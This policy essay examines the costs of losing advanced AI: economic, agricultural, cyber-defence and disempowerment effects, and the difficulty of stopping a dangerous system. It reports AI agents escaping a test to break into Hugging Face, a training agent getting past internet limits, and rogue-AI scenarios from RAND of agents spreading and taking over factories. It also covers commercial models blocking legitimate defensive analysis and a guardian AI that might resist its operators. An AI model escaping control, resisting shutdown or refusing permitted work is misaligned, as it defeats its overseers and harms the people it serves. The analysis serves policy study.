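A country could lose access to advanced AI through sanctions, a trade dispute or its own ban. Its people would still have any open-weight models they had already downloaded, and some would reach foreign services through VPNs, as Italians did in 2023. The main limit would be the number of suitable chips in the country. A government with few chips would have to decide who could use them: hospitals, tax offices or private firms.

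If AI had raised the country's output by 2%, a year without it would cost about 2% of output, plus the cost of going back to older methods. The real gain is probably smaller at present, judging from Yotzov and colleagues' survey. But some losses could outlast the ban, because firms abroad would still have AI. Exporters could lose contracts to those firms and never win them back, and programmers might emigrate.

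If the cut-off extended to foreign cloud computing and software updates, it would do far more damage than the loss of language models alone. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of what makes countries resilient to global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) warn about infrastructure that a country relies on but that lies outside its borders, such as the Panama Canal or satellite navigation. A country cannot send its own engineers to repair such infrastructure, and most countries could not send them to repair the data centres that run their banks' and hospitals' software.

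### All advanced AI halted for a year

If governments could enforce a worldwide halt, people could not switch to a foreign service or an open-weight model. Computers, power stations and older machine learning would keep working. Technology would be roughly where it was in 2021, when people could feed themselves, treat the sick and run power grids without advanced AI.

However, changes in society since 2021 have created weak points that would cause trouble at different times. Grid operators would have to handle the sudden fall in data centres' electricity use within seconds. Offices that had cut staff would be overloaded in the first weeks, while unmaintained code and unpaid debts would cause damage over months.

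Essential services would have time to adjust. If staff could deliver 95% of normal supply by hand, a five-day stock would cover the shortfall for 100 days, long enough to hire drivers and planners or bring some back from retirement. Most workers did their jobs without a chatbot only a few years ago. But some people would lose something important immediately. For example, blind people who use AI to describe what their phone's camera shows would have to go back to asking a sighted person, and wait longer for an answer.

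Working industry would do a lot to help a country withstand the loss of AI. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a much harsher loss, in which the United States can neither grow crops nor trade and has to make food by other means. It argues that large food reserves would give the country time to increase production, and that its varied industry might mostly keep running. If that is even roughly right, a rich country with power and factories could cope with the loss of its AI. A financial slump would probably do the most widespread harm, and its depth is very hard to predict.

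### AI lost together with electricity

A severe solar storm can damage the large transformers that power grids depend on. A nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere can damage electronics across a continent. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, add cyberattacks and an extreme pandemic to the possible causes of a worldwide grid failure, and note that a large transformer takes 12 to 24 months to make. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, mention that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped their control.

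Researchers still disagree about how bad a solar storm could be. Jehn and colleagues report that published estimates range from a large but manageable disruption to the loss of 10 to 15% of the global economy. Operators can switch a grid off before a storm arrives, which makes damage much less likely.

Operators restart a dead grid by using power stations that can start without outside electricity to power small areas, which they then join together. After the Iberian blackout, Spain had eight such areas running about three hours after the collapse, which allowed it to reconnect partly to the rest of Europe, according to Power Peak Digest. But some first attempts failed, and several lines repeatedly disconnected. After a worldwide failure with damaged transformers, operators would have no working neighbouring grid to connect to.

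Moersdorf and colleagues modelled how a worldwide loss of electricity would affect the four crops that provide 57% of the calories people eat. They compared farmland around the world to estimate how much yields depend on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil, and then predicted yields with those inputs reduced. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop and nitrogen fertiliser falls to about 12% of normal, but tractors keep running because stored diesel would cover more than a year of farm use. After that, farmers have only draught animals, manure and whatever irrigation works without power. The table shows the predicted falls in yield.

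| Crop | First year | After stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

The world's food reserves typically last four to seven months, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. By the stock formula, they would cover a 48% shortfall for about 8 to 15 months and a 35% shortfall for about 11 to 20 months. These estimates assume that people everywhere share the food equally and can move it to where it is needed, which is very optimistic without working ports and railways. On the other hand, people could eat much of the maize and soybeans that now feed livestock.

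The yield estimates are probably also too optimistic. The model leaves out seed supply, and many farmers buy new seed every year from large companies that would have stopped producing it. It also compares regions at a single point in time, but farmers who have just run out of diesel lack the oxen and skills of those who have always worked without tractors. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial farming, was that yields would fall by 60%.

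According to Denkenberger and colleagues, even pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 tonnes of dry crop per hectare could feed everyone. A rough calculation supports this, but only just. About 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would produce nearly 2 billion tonnes. At 4,000 kilocalories per kilogram, that is about 2,600 kilocalories a day for each of 8.2 billion people, before subtracting seed and losses to rats and mould.

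ALLFED's *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* summarises a more confident 2016 paper by Cole and others, which concluded that non-industrial methods could feed the world several times over. The methods proposed in this research include planting more land, growing more beans and other crops that fix nitrogen, and extracting food from leaves. Many of them have not been tested in practice. ALLFED is a non-profit that promotes such preparations, and Denkenberger and several of the other researchers belong to it.

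Transport and organisation would be harder problems than the total food supply. Cities would run short of water long before the world ran short of grain, because pumps need power. Denkenberger and colleagues propose a radio network with its own power supply to tell people how to make water safe and where to go. They estimate that the radios, tested instructions and planning would cost about $30 million. ALLFED's *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* reports another 2016 study, which found that nearly everyone could meet their other basic needs in the short and medium term.

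AI plays no part in any of these estimates. If AI stopped while the power stayed on, pumps, fertiliser factories and tractors would still work, and none of the losses in the crop model would occur. Losing AI during a power outage could slow repairs if engineers had come to rely on it to plan them, but restoring power would do far more good than restoring AI. Florian Jehn, who worked on the crop study, said in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* that many of its worst predictions would not come true if power returned within a few months.

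### Sudden loss in an economy that AI runs

No economy yet depends on AI the way today's economies depend on electricity. If one did, losing AI could be as bad as a long blackout, but a disaster on that scale requires several assumptions:

- AI does work that keeps people alive, such as balancing the power grid and treating water.
- People can't do enough of that work themselves, because they are too few, too slow or out of practice.
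- No simpler system, such as fixed rules or old controllers, can do enough of it either.
- The loss affects every substitute at once, including rival models and stored copies.
- Repairs take longer than stocks last.

Suppose people could deliver only 10% of normal supply without AI. A five-day stock would last less than six days, or about 12 if everyone immediately cut consumption by half. If training enough staff took 90 days, the region would need a stock of 81 days at normal consumption, or 36 at half. To get through those 90 days with only five days' stock and no rationing, people would have to deliver more than 94% of normal supply from the first day. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a society that had lost the necessary skills could not rely on relearning them in time.

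Partial losses could also be worse than they look, because factories depend on one another's products. During the Second World War, destroying around 30% of Japan's industrial capacity cut production by around 80%, according to figures cited by Jehn and colleagues. An AI-run economy could be similarly vulnerable if a few AI systems coordinated everything else.

Falling back on simpler systems is the most promising way to recover. When Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital parts of Ukraine's power grid, operators went back to manual control. Jehn and colleagues say newer grids are less likely to allow this. If engineers removed manual switches because AI never needed them, they would lose the easiest way to recover. The AI-run economy would also need an equivalent of the power stations that can restart a dead grid, such as a small set of controls that could run a data centre and its power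 supply without AI. Otherwise, restarting the grid might require AI that could not run until the grid was back.

If power and hardware survive, the hardest assumption to justify is that every substitute fails at once. Parameters are easy to copy, and a bug in one company's model need not affect its rivals' models. All of them could still fail because of a shared flaw, a very successful attack, or a deliberate worldwide shutdown ordered because the models had proved dangerous. In such a shutdown, governments might be able to choose which systems to stop first and could keep the water running for a few more days, unless the danger was too urgent.

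### Could a loss end civilisation?

Even a loss that killed millions of people would not necessarily end civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out what an argument that a disaster would end civilisation must prove. It considers disasters that AI might cause, but its reasoning applies equally to disasters caused by losing AI. It distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain real influence over their future. Each needs its own explanation of why the damage would be permanent.

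Sienicki and Sienicki break a catastrophe into steps. The first failure must spread, people must fail to contain it, and survivors must be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. If p is the probability of a catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes, the probability of a permanent outcome through that catastrophe is p × (1 − Q). For illustration, if p is 2% and Q is 95%, the result is 0.1%. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own, and they count slow disempowerment without a catastrophe separately.

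By their definition, a world could recover without restoring today's technology or institutions. It would count as recovered if it could feed, govern and defend itself, even if it never rebuilt advanced AI. A century of poverty would not prove that a collapse was irreversible unless something prevented survivors from ever rebuilding.

Losing AI is also unlikely to lead to permanent disempowerment, because it removes the systems people had handed power to. A society might still lack the skills and institutions to govern itself, but it would have strong reasons to rebuild them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can keep their equipment and expertise but lose the ability to coordinate their use. Losing that ability could make a collapse much worse, but it gives no reason to think survivors would never learn to coordinate again.

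Researchers have debated recovery from collapse mostly in connection with nuclear war and pandemics. In a 2020 essay, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued that a collapse was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even if it killed 99.99% of people. About 800,000 would remain, probably in many separate groups, and they could live on leftover supplies while they relearned how to farm. The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks humanity would probably recover, and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he cites the rebuilding of Hiroshima as an example of human resilience. But he worries that survivors might lack easily mined coal when they tried to industrialise again.

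Both arguments are weaker if food supplies fail for a long time. If a plague kills most people quickly, the survivors inherit full warehouses, but in a famine people eat the stocks before they die. Hiroshima recovered with help from the rest of Japan, and after a worldwide collapse there would be no such outside help. Still, these objections are mainly reasons to expect more deaths and a slower recovery. Extinction would require every group to fail, including farmers who use few industrial inputs. In Moersdorf and colleagues' crop model, African yields fall by about 26% on average, much less than North American yields do.

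Denkenberger and colleagues agree that losing industry would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, but give three reasons why civilisation might not recover. People may have used up the easily reached fuels and minerals, the climate may become less stable than it has been over the past 10,000 years, and survivors may permanently lose technical knowledge. If recovery took long enough, a supervolcano or an asteroid could then kill everyone left.

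The researchers' numbers are guesses. At a 2018 conference, they asked an audience interested in existential risk how much a worldwide loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential. The average answer was 16%. Half the audience chose the top band, from 10% to 100%, which the researchers counted as 30%. One of the researchers, Anders Sandberg, made a separate estimate that averaged 7%. Both figures assume that industry has stopped, so neither applies to losing AI alone.

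Of the three reasons, only the loss of knowledge could follow directly from losing AI. Mines and power stations would survive, and stopping AI would not destabilise the climate. If AI systems had held the only usable account of how to make medicines or run a chip factory, survivors would have to work it out again. That could take generations, but people discovered most of what they know without AI.

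## Would losing AI leave defenders weaker than attackers?

Losing AI could leave people less safe than if nobody had ever built it, but mainly if attackers keep theirs. Suppose criminals attempt 100 break-ins a week on a country's computers and defenders stop 95, so 5 succeed. Then both sides adopt AI. The criminals now attempt 1,000 a week and the defenders stop 998, so 2 succeed. If only the defenders lose AI and they go back to stopping 95%, 50 attacks succeed each week, ten times as many as before AI. If both sides lose it, the number returns to 5.

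These numbers are invented, and the real result could be worse. A team that could stop 95 of 100 attempts might be overwhelmed by 1,000, and it may have lost staff or skill while AI did the work. If it stopped only 90%, 100 attacks a week would succeed when only the defenders had lost AI, and 10 when both sides had. So even if both sides lose AI, defenders who have let their older defences decay can end up worse off than they were before AI.

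Whether attackers and defenders would both lose AI depends on the cause. A war that wrecked the world's AI chips would affect both sides, but a law against using AI would affect defenders more, because attackers are more likely to break it.

### How AI finds and repairs software flaws

Many break-ins exploit flaws in software, so defenders try to fix the flaws before attackers can use them. An AI model can read a program's code and pick out possible flaws. Other software then runs the program to check whether each flaw is real. The model writes a patch to fix the flaw, and further tests check that the patch works without breaking anything else. The people who maintain the program still have to review and release the patch, and users have to install it.

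DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the automated part of this process in a contest that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, says the teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, DARPA reports. They took 45 minutes on average and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11.

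Repairs have been much slower outside the contest. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 200 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for only 97, or 6%. These figures come from its public dashboard, as quoted on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026). Anthropic attributes the gap to the human effort needed to verify and fix each flaw. Some of the reports were also probably only weeks old. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

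If the speed of repairs depends mainly on how many people are available to make them, losing the AI that finds flaws would do little damage at first, because maintainers would still have about 1,500 reported flaws to fix. But an attacker who kept a similar model could find many of the same flaws before maintainers fixed them.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models would survive a shutdown order, since nobody can recall the copies. People who hold a copy can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. A government could close the large data centres in its territory, but it would have trouble finding every smaller set of chips able to run a copy.

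In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how well two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and closed models, whose parameters are private, perform cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a longer exercise in a simulated company network, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

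A defender who loses the newest closed models but keeps open-weight ones falls back by roughly the lag between the two. The defender then has no lead over attackers who use open-weight models, but has similar tools. A defender who loses all AI is much worse off, because attackers with GLM-5.2 would still have most of the help AI could give them in early 2026.

The lag also limits how long defenders have to prepare. If they use the best models to find flaws and fix them within 4 to 7 months (about 120 to 210 days), attackers who later get a similar open-weight model will find many of those flaws already fixed. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. At that pace, a typical hospital could not patch a flaw before attackers got a similar model, though a typical bank could.

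AISI's estimate is less certain for the newest models. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would match those two between August and November 2026. But in a later test by British and American government institutes, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, was still far behind the leading American models on attack tasks, according to The Decoder. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests don't measure how the models would do against a well-defended company.

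### What defenders lost in June and July 2026

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 left defenders with unequal access to AI. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join at Anthropic's invitation, but Anthropic then told it that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. ENISA therefore lost an improvement it had expected, rather than a tool it already relied on.

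Security experts objected within days. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the US government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported their fear that AI companies would remove abilities defenders need, while Chinese developers and government-backed hackers kept similar tools. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

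Anthropic's statement in its own defence weakens the claim that defenders lost a lot. The company said that the ability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5, and that defenders used it every day (quoted in Willison, 2026). If so, defenders could have switched to those models for the same work, and the order would have done little to stop attackers.

Allied governments were more concerned about who controlled access. G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). In July, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed guidance, due by the end of the year, on how European organisations should get access to such models. The guidance should include contingency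 measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission also wants Europe to build its own frontier models, and notes that existing models, including open ones, can strengthen its defences.

Five U.S. senators (2026) warned in August that infrastructure operators and allies would plan for the risk of sudden withdrawals, perhaps by choosing Chinese models. They wrote their letter more than seven weeks after the order and mentioned no attack that succeeded because a defender had lost Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The June warnings were mostly forecasts about a longer or repeated loss.

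A clearer example of a one-sided loss came in July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents were running on its own models, which had escaped a test. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Fortune (2026) reported that the models that blocked the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

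Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Open-weight models are a good fallback because an outsider cannot withdraw a copy that a defender already holds, which is also why they can survive a shutdown. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. It was unusually well placed to do this because it had AI engineers and suitable computers, while a small hospital might have neither.

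### Disease and war

Natural diseases do not use AI, so losing it cannot give them an advantage over people. AI can search news and medical reports for signs of an outbreak and help scientists design drugs and vaccines. Before advanced AI existed, doctors reported unusual cases, laboratories identified the cause, and health officials traced contacts. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated service, and ProMED, an email list edited by people, sent alerts about the outbreak in Wuhan within about half an hour of each other. In January 2020, scientists designed Moderna's Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing and manufacturing it took most of the year.

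Attackers could have an advantage if they had used an open-weight model to engineer a disease and health agencies had lost their own models. The size of that advantage is unclear, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. Isolation, masks and vaccines could still work against the disease, although health agencies might have less time to use them.

Militaries use AI to sort satellite images, summarise intelligence and plan supplies. Older machine learning also helps some drones stay on course when an enemy jams their radio link. Without these systems, analysts would look through fewer images and pilots would have to control drones more directly. If both sides in a war lost AI, each would return to slower methods, but if only one side did, it might be slower than the other to spot an attack and choose a response.

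A rival would have a strong reason to cheat on an agreed halt, because it could gain an advantage by continuing in secret. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model. Nuclear deterrence limits how much a rival could gain by cheating. Submarines, missiles and early-warning radar predate advanced AI, so a nuclear-armed country that lost its AI could still retaliate.

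### When defenders could cope

Losing AI might hurt attackers more than defenders. A criminal who relied on a model to make up for a lack of skill might have to give up, whereas a bank would still have its security staff and could openly hire more. Skilled government hackers would lose less than such a criminal. But this helps defenders only if attackers lose their AI too, which is unlikely for anyone who has an open-weight model and the chips to run it.

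Once users have installed a patch, the flaw stays closed even if the AI that found it disappears. But programmers can introduce new flaws as they add code, and equipment that nobody updates never gets the patch. Passwords, backups, separate networks and staff who can disconnect a machine also work without a language model. They can limit the damage from an attack that AI planned, though staff might not keep up with thousands of attacks at once.

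A halt to AI development would also stop attackers from getting better models, so defenders' gains from each new patch would last longer. This is true only if the halt applies to everyone. If the leading American companies stopped and Chinese open-weight developers continued at their recent pace, the open-weight models could catch up in 4 to 7 months. Defenders could use the new models too, unless the law forbade it.

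The table applies these points to cyber defence. The entries are judgements that assume defenders still have most of the staff they had before AI.

| What is lost | What attackers keep | What protects defenders | Position compared with having no AI on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders' newest models | Open-weight models, perhaps some closed ones | Older or open-weight models, past repairs | Probably no worse |
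| Everyone's access to closed models | Open-weight models | The same open-weight models, if they have chips and staff to run them | Probably similar |
| All AI, but only for defenders | Everything they had | Past repairs and older defences | Worse, and increasingly so if attackers' models improve |
| All AI, for everyone | Their own skills | Past repairs and older defences | Similar or slightly better at first |

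A badly designed shutdown could cause the dangerous situation in the third row by banning hospitals and power companies from using AI that criminals can still run.

### A single AI guardian

Some writers have suggested a stronger form of protection, in which one powerful AI guards all of humanity. In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that an "AI Nanny" deserved serious study, though he did not firmly recommend it. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and connected to surveillance systems around the world. It would stop people from developing dangerous technologies, including more advanced AI, until they understood those technologies better. The design would strongly discourage it from changing its own goals and require it to hand over power within 200 years.

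In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a broader idea, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a powerful AI, a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Bostrom thought that a singleton could solve some problems of global coordination, such as arms races, but that a bad one could do great harm.

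The case for a guardian is strongest for threats that need to succeed only once. If any of a thousand laboratories could release a deadly virus, national governments would have to stop every one of them, and a single careless country could endanger the rest. A guardian that watched all the laboratories would not depend on every country being careful.

However, the guardian would be a single point of failure for every defence that people had handed over to it. If its chance of failing were only 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one failure over the 200 years Goertzel allows would be about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A brief failure might do no harm, but a long one would leave people exposed to the threats the guardian had been holding back, perhaps with no army, inspectors or security engineers of their own.

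The harm from losing a guardian AI would depend on how it had protected people. If it had destroyed stocks of dangerous viruses and repaired the world's software, much of that protection would remain. If it had only watched people and stopped them from using weapons they could still build, all those threats could return at once. The longer the AI had held them back, the less practice anyone would have in dealing with them.

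Spare copies of the guardian in different countries would protect against a fire or a broken cable, but not against a flaw that every copy shared. Several guardians with different designs would be less likely to fail together, though they might disagree, and one might try to disable the others. A singleton could contain many separate machines and human institutions, so one breakdown wouldn't necessarily stop it. But a single authority would still make its final decisions, and nobody outside could overrule a bad one.

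A guardian's operators would also need a way to stop it if it became dangerous. But an attacker who gained access to that control could use it to remove humanity's protection, and a guardian able to resist the attacker might resist its operators too.

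## Does dependence make a dangerous AI system too costly to stop?

Dependence can leave people with the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI system, but no acceptable way of using them. No well-documented case of this exists so far. When governments and companies have wanted to stop an AI system, they have usually done so, and users have managed without it. The danger lies in societies that depend on AI much more than today's do, and in emergency measures so broad that they would also cut off electricity or the internet.

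Suppose an AI system dispatches a city's ambulances, and a fault that nobody can find makes it send some to the wrong address, so that one person a week dies. The manager has the authority and the means to switch it off. But the city has laid off its dispatchers, and new ones need nine weeks' training. Until they are ready, three people a week would die without the AI. If the manager stops the system at once, 27 people die before the new dispatchers start work. If she never stops it, 52 die every year. Her best choice is to keep it running while the dispatchers train and then switch it off, in which case nine people die.

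In any single week, though, leaving the system on looks better than stopping it, because one person dies instead of three. A manager who decides week by week and never pays for the training will leave the system on indefinitely.

Governments have faced a similar problem with financial companies. The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008, and markets panicked. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. AIG had caused its own losses, but it owed money to banks around the world, and officials judged that its failure would do too much damage to everyone else. A bank that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful, and an AI provider might likewise take more risks if it knew that hospitals could not do without it.

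People may also object to losing a system they merely like. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers within days. These users were more attached to it than dependent on it, since the newer model could do most of the same work.

### Irreversible entanglement

In a 2025 paper, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang used the phrase "irreversible entanglement" to describe a society that depends on AI too heavily to switch it off. They argue that the process starts with competition, as firms and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. This is plausible, but competition also rewards reliability, and regulators can limit automation, as they do by requiring two pilots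 in an airliner.

Part of the argument is a forecast that markets and infrastructure will come to rely on AI as it takes over more decisions, and that people will lose the skills they would need to take control again. The evidence on lost skills is mixed, and most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had not changed their staff numbers.

Dependence can make a dangerous AI system very costly to stop, but it does not make stopping impossible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI to the power grid, which a country cannot shut down without immense cost. But grid operators in Texas did shut down part of theirs in 2021 to save the rest. A high cost means that only a serious danger can justify a stop, and it gives people a reason to stop part of a system instead of all of it.

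The argument that dependence could prevent a shutdown is strongest for armed forces. A country that removed AI from its defences might be unable to protect itself against rivals that kept it. Good manual systems and well-trained staff would help, but they might still be too slow, so no country may be willing to shut down its AI alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it, much as Kaczynski had argued thirty years earlier. "Irreversible" is probably too strong, since people can rebuild a fallback while the AI keeps running, as the ambulance manager could. But a fallback costs money and puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals don't pay for one, so the competition that created the dependence would also discourage people from reversing it.

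### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people might also fail to stop AI because they no longer have enough influence to do so. The argument does not require any AI system to seek power or any sudden jump in AI ability. It consists of six claims, each open to doubt.

| Claim | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees it | Many have served only a few people, so the starting point may be worse than the claim suggests |
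| People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work | Pensioners do no paid work, but still have a lot of influence in many countries |
| If AI does the work, people have less influence of both kinds | People could keep their votes, own shares in AI companies or receive part of the profits |
| Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI would pursue the rewards more effectively | AI could also help officials detect and punish the behaviour |
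| Lost influence in one area spreads to others, as when rich companies shape the law | Voters could also use the law to restrain rich companies |
| People end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves | Every earlier trend would have to continue for a long time without correction |

About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI replaced most workers, people would earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would also depend less on its citizens' work and might respond less to their wishes.

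Oil-producing countries offer a partial test. Several governments that rely on oil revenue give their citizens a comfortable income but little say in how the country is run. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that a government's source of revenue matters less if the country has strong institutions before the revenue arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might receive enough income to live well. In what they call relative disempowerment, people could grow richer while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people could struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looked prosperous. The paper supports these scenarios mainly with historical comparison and economic reasoning.

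Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to give up skills before AI can replace them, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. If students think that AI will soon do a job, fewer will train for it, and employers will spend less on teaching it. This would make stopping AI more harmful, even in jobs that people still did themselves.

Entanglement and disempowerment need different remedies. A city with trained dispatchers can safely switch off its dispatching system, which removes the obstacle that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. But trained dispatchers don't help if the people who profit from the system decide whether it stays on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, and that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it.

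### What a large-scale stop would cost bystanders

People already depend so much on electricity and the internet that some ways of stopping AI would be extremely harmful. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered an extreme case in which an AI system has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. He examined three options the United States might try at short notice without other countries' help: nuclear explosions high above the Earth to damage electronics, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

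The explosions could cripple power grids, and losing electricity and AI together could lead to famine. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack, which could start a nuclear war. An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the control of infrastructure. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody had prepared, and harm to people's wellbeing that would depend on which services failed and for how long. The specialised tools would do less damage if they worked, but they remain speculative and might themselves escape control.

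Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is more important than any response. His analysis is preliminary and does not estimate deaths or financial losses. His test for using nuclear explosions is that they must do more damage to the AI's ability to threaten people than to people's ability to respond, and this test applies to other measures too. The more a society relies on AI for its defence, the harder it is for a general shutdown to pass.

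*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's most senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human direction and are now spreading and taking control of factories.

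In all four runs, participants doubted that the United States could shut down connected machines on a wide scale. They wanted to stop only the most dangerous ones, but did not know which those were or how to work with the companies that owned them. They also lacked a list of infrastructure to disconnect first. They expected their emergency measures to significantly affect society and the economy, but could not tell by how much.

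They also disagreed about what to do, depending on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for war, but if an AI system had acted alone, they wanted China's help. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues present the exercise as a way to find out what officials would need to know, and it cannot predict what a real government would do. But it suggests that a government could hesitate because nobody had worked out how much harm stopping the AI system would cause, even if the harm would be small.

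*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to even a single data centre. If the companies involved refused to act, officials' most realistic option would be to go to court, which takes time. Once they had permission, they might still not know which building to disconnect, and backup power could keep it running.

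Colgan and colleagues rank cutting the power last of six responses, after measures such as disconnecting the system from networks, having its developer shut it down and having the data centre's operator close the site. Cutting the power is the least precise response and the most disruptive. A data centre may also house computers that banks or hospitals use for unrelated work, and suddenly disconnecting a large one could disturb the local grid.

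Officials might have to consider cutting the power if, for example, the developer refused to stop its own system for commercial or legal reasons. Dependence makes such a refusal more likely, because the developer would lose more revenue by stopping and might face claims from customers harmed by the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues' conclusions cover only US law and systems that could not quickly restart elsewhere.

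### Narrow stops

OpenAI chose a much narrower stop in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. The company said it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. No patients or passengers rely on a model in training, so a pause mainly affects its developer. Without tools, a model can still answer questions but cannot act on other computers.

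The table compares stops from the narrowest to the broadest. The ratings are judgements based on today's dependence on AI.

| Stop | What people lose | Cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | A future model, or some time | Very low |
| Remove a model's access to tools | Tasks that agents do on other systems | Low, unless an essential service relies on those agents |
| Withdraw one model | The products built on it | Low while older or rival models can replace it |
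| Close a data centre | Everything that runs there | Moderate, and higher if the grid is unprepared |
| Shut down the internet | Communications, many payments and much remote control | Very high |
| Damage electronics with nuclear explosions | Electricity and much of industry | Catastrophic |

Narrow stops are useful only while people can still tell which system is dangerous and control it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Companies are therefore trying to combine defences that would detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

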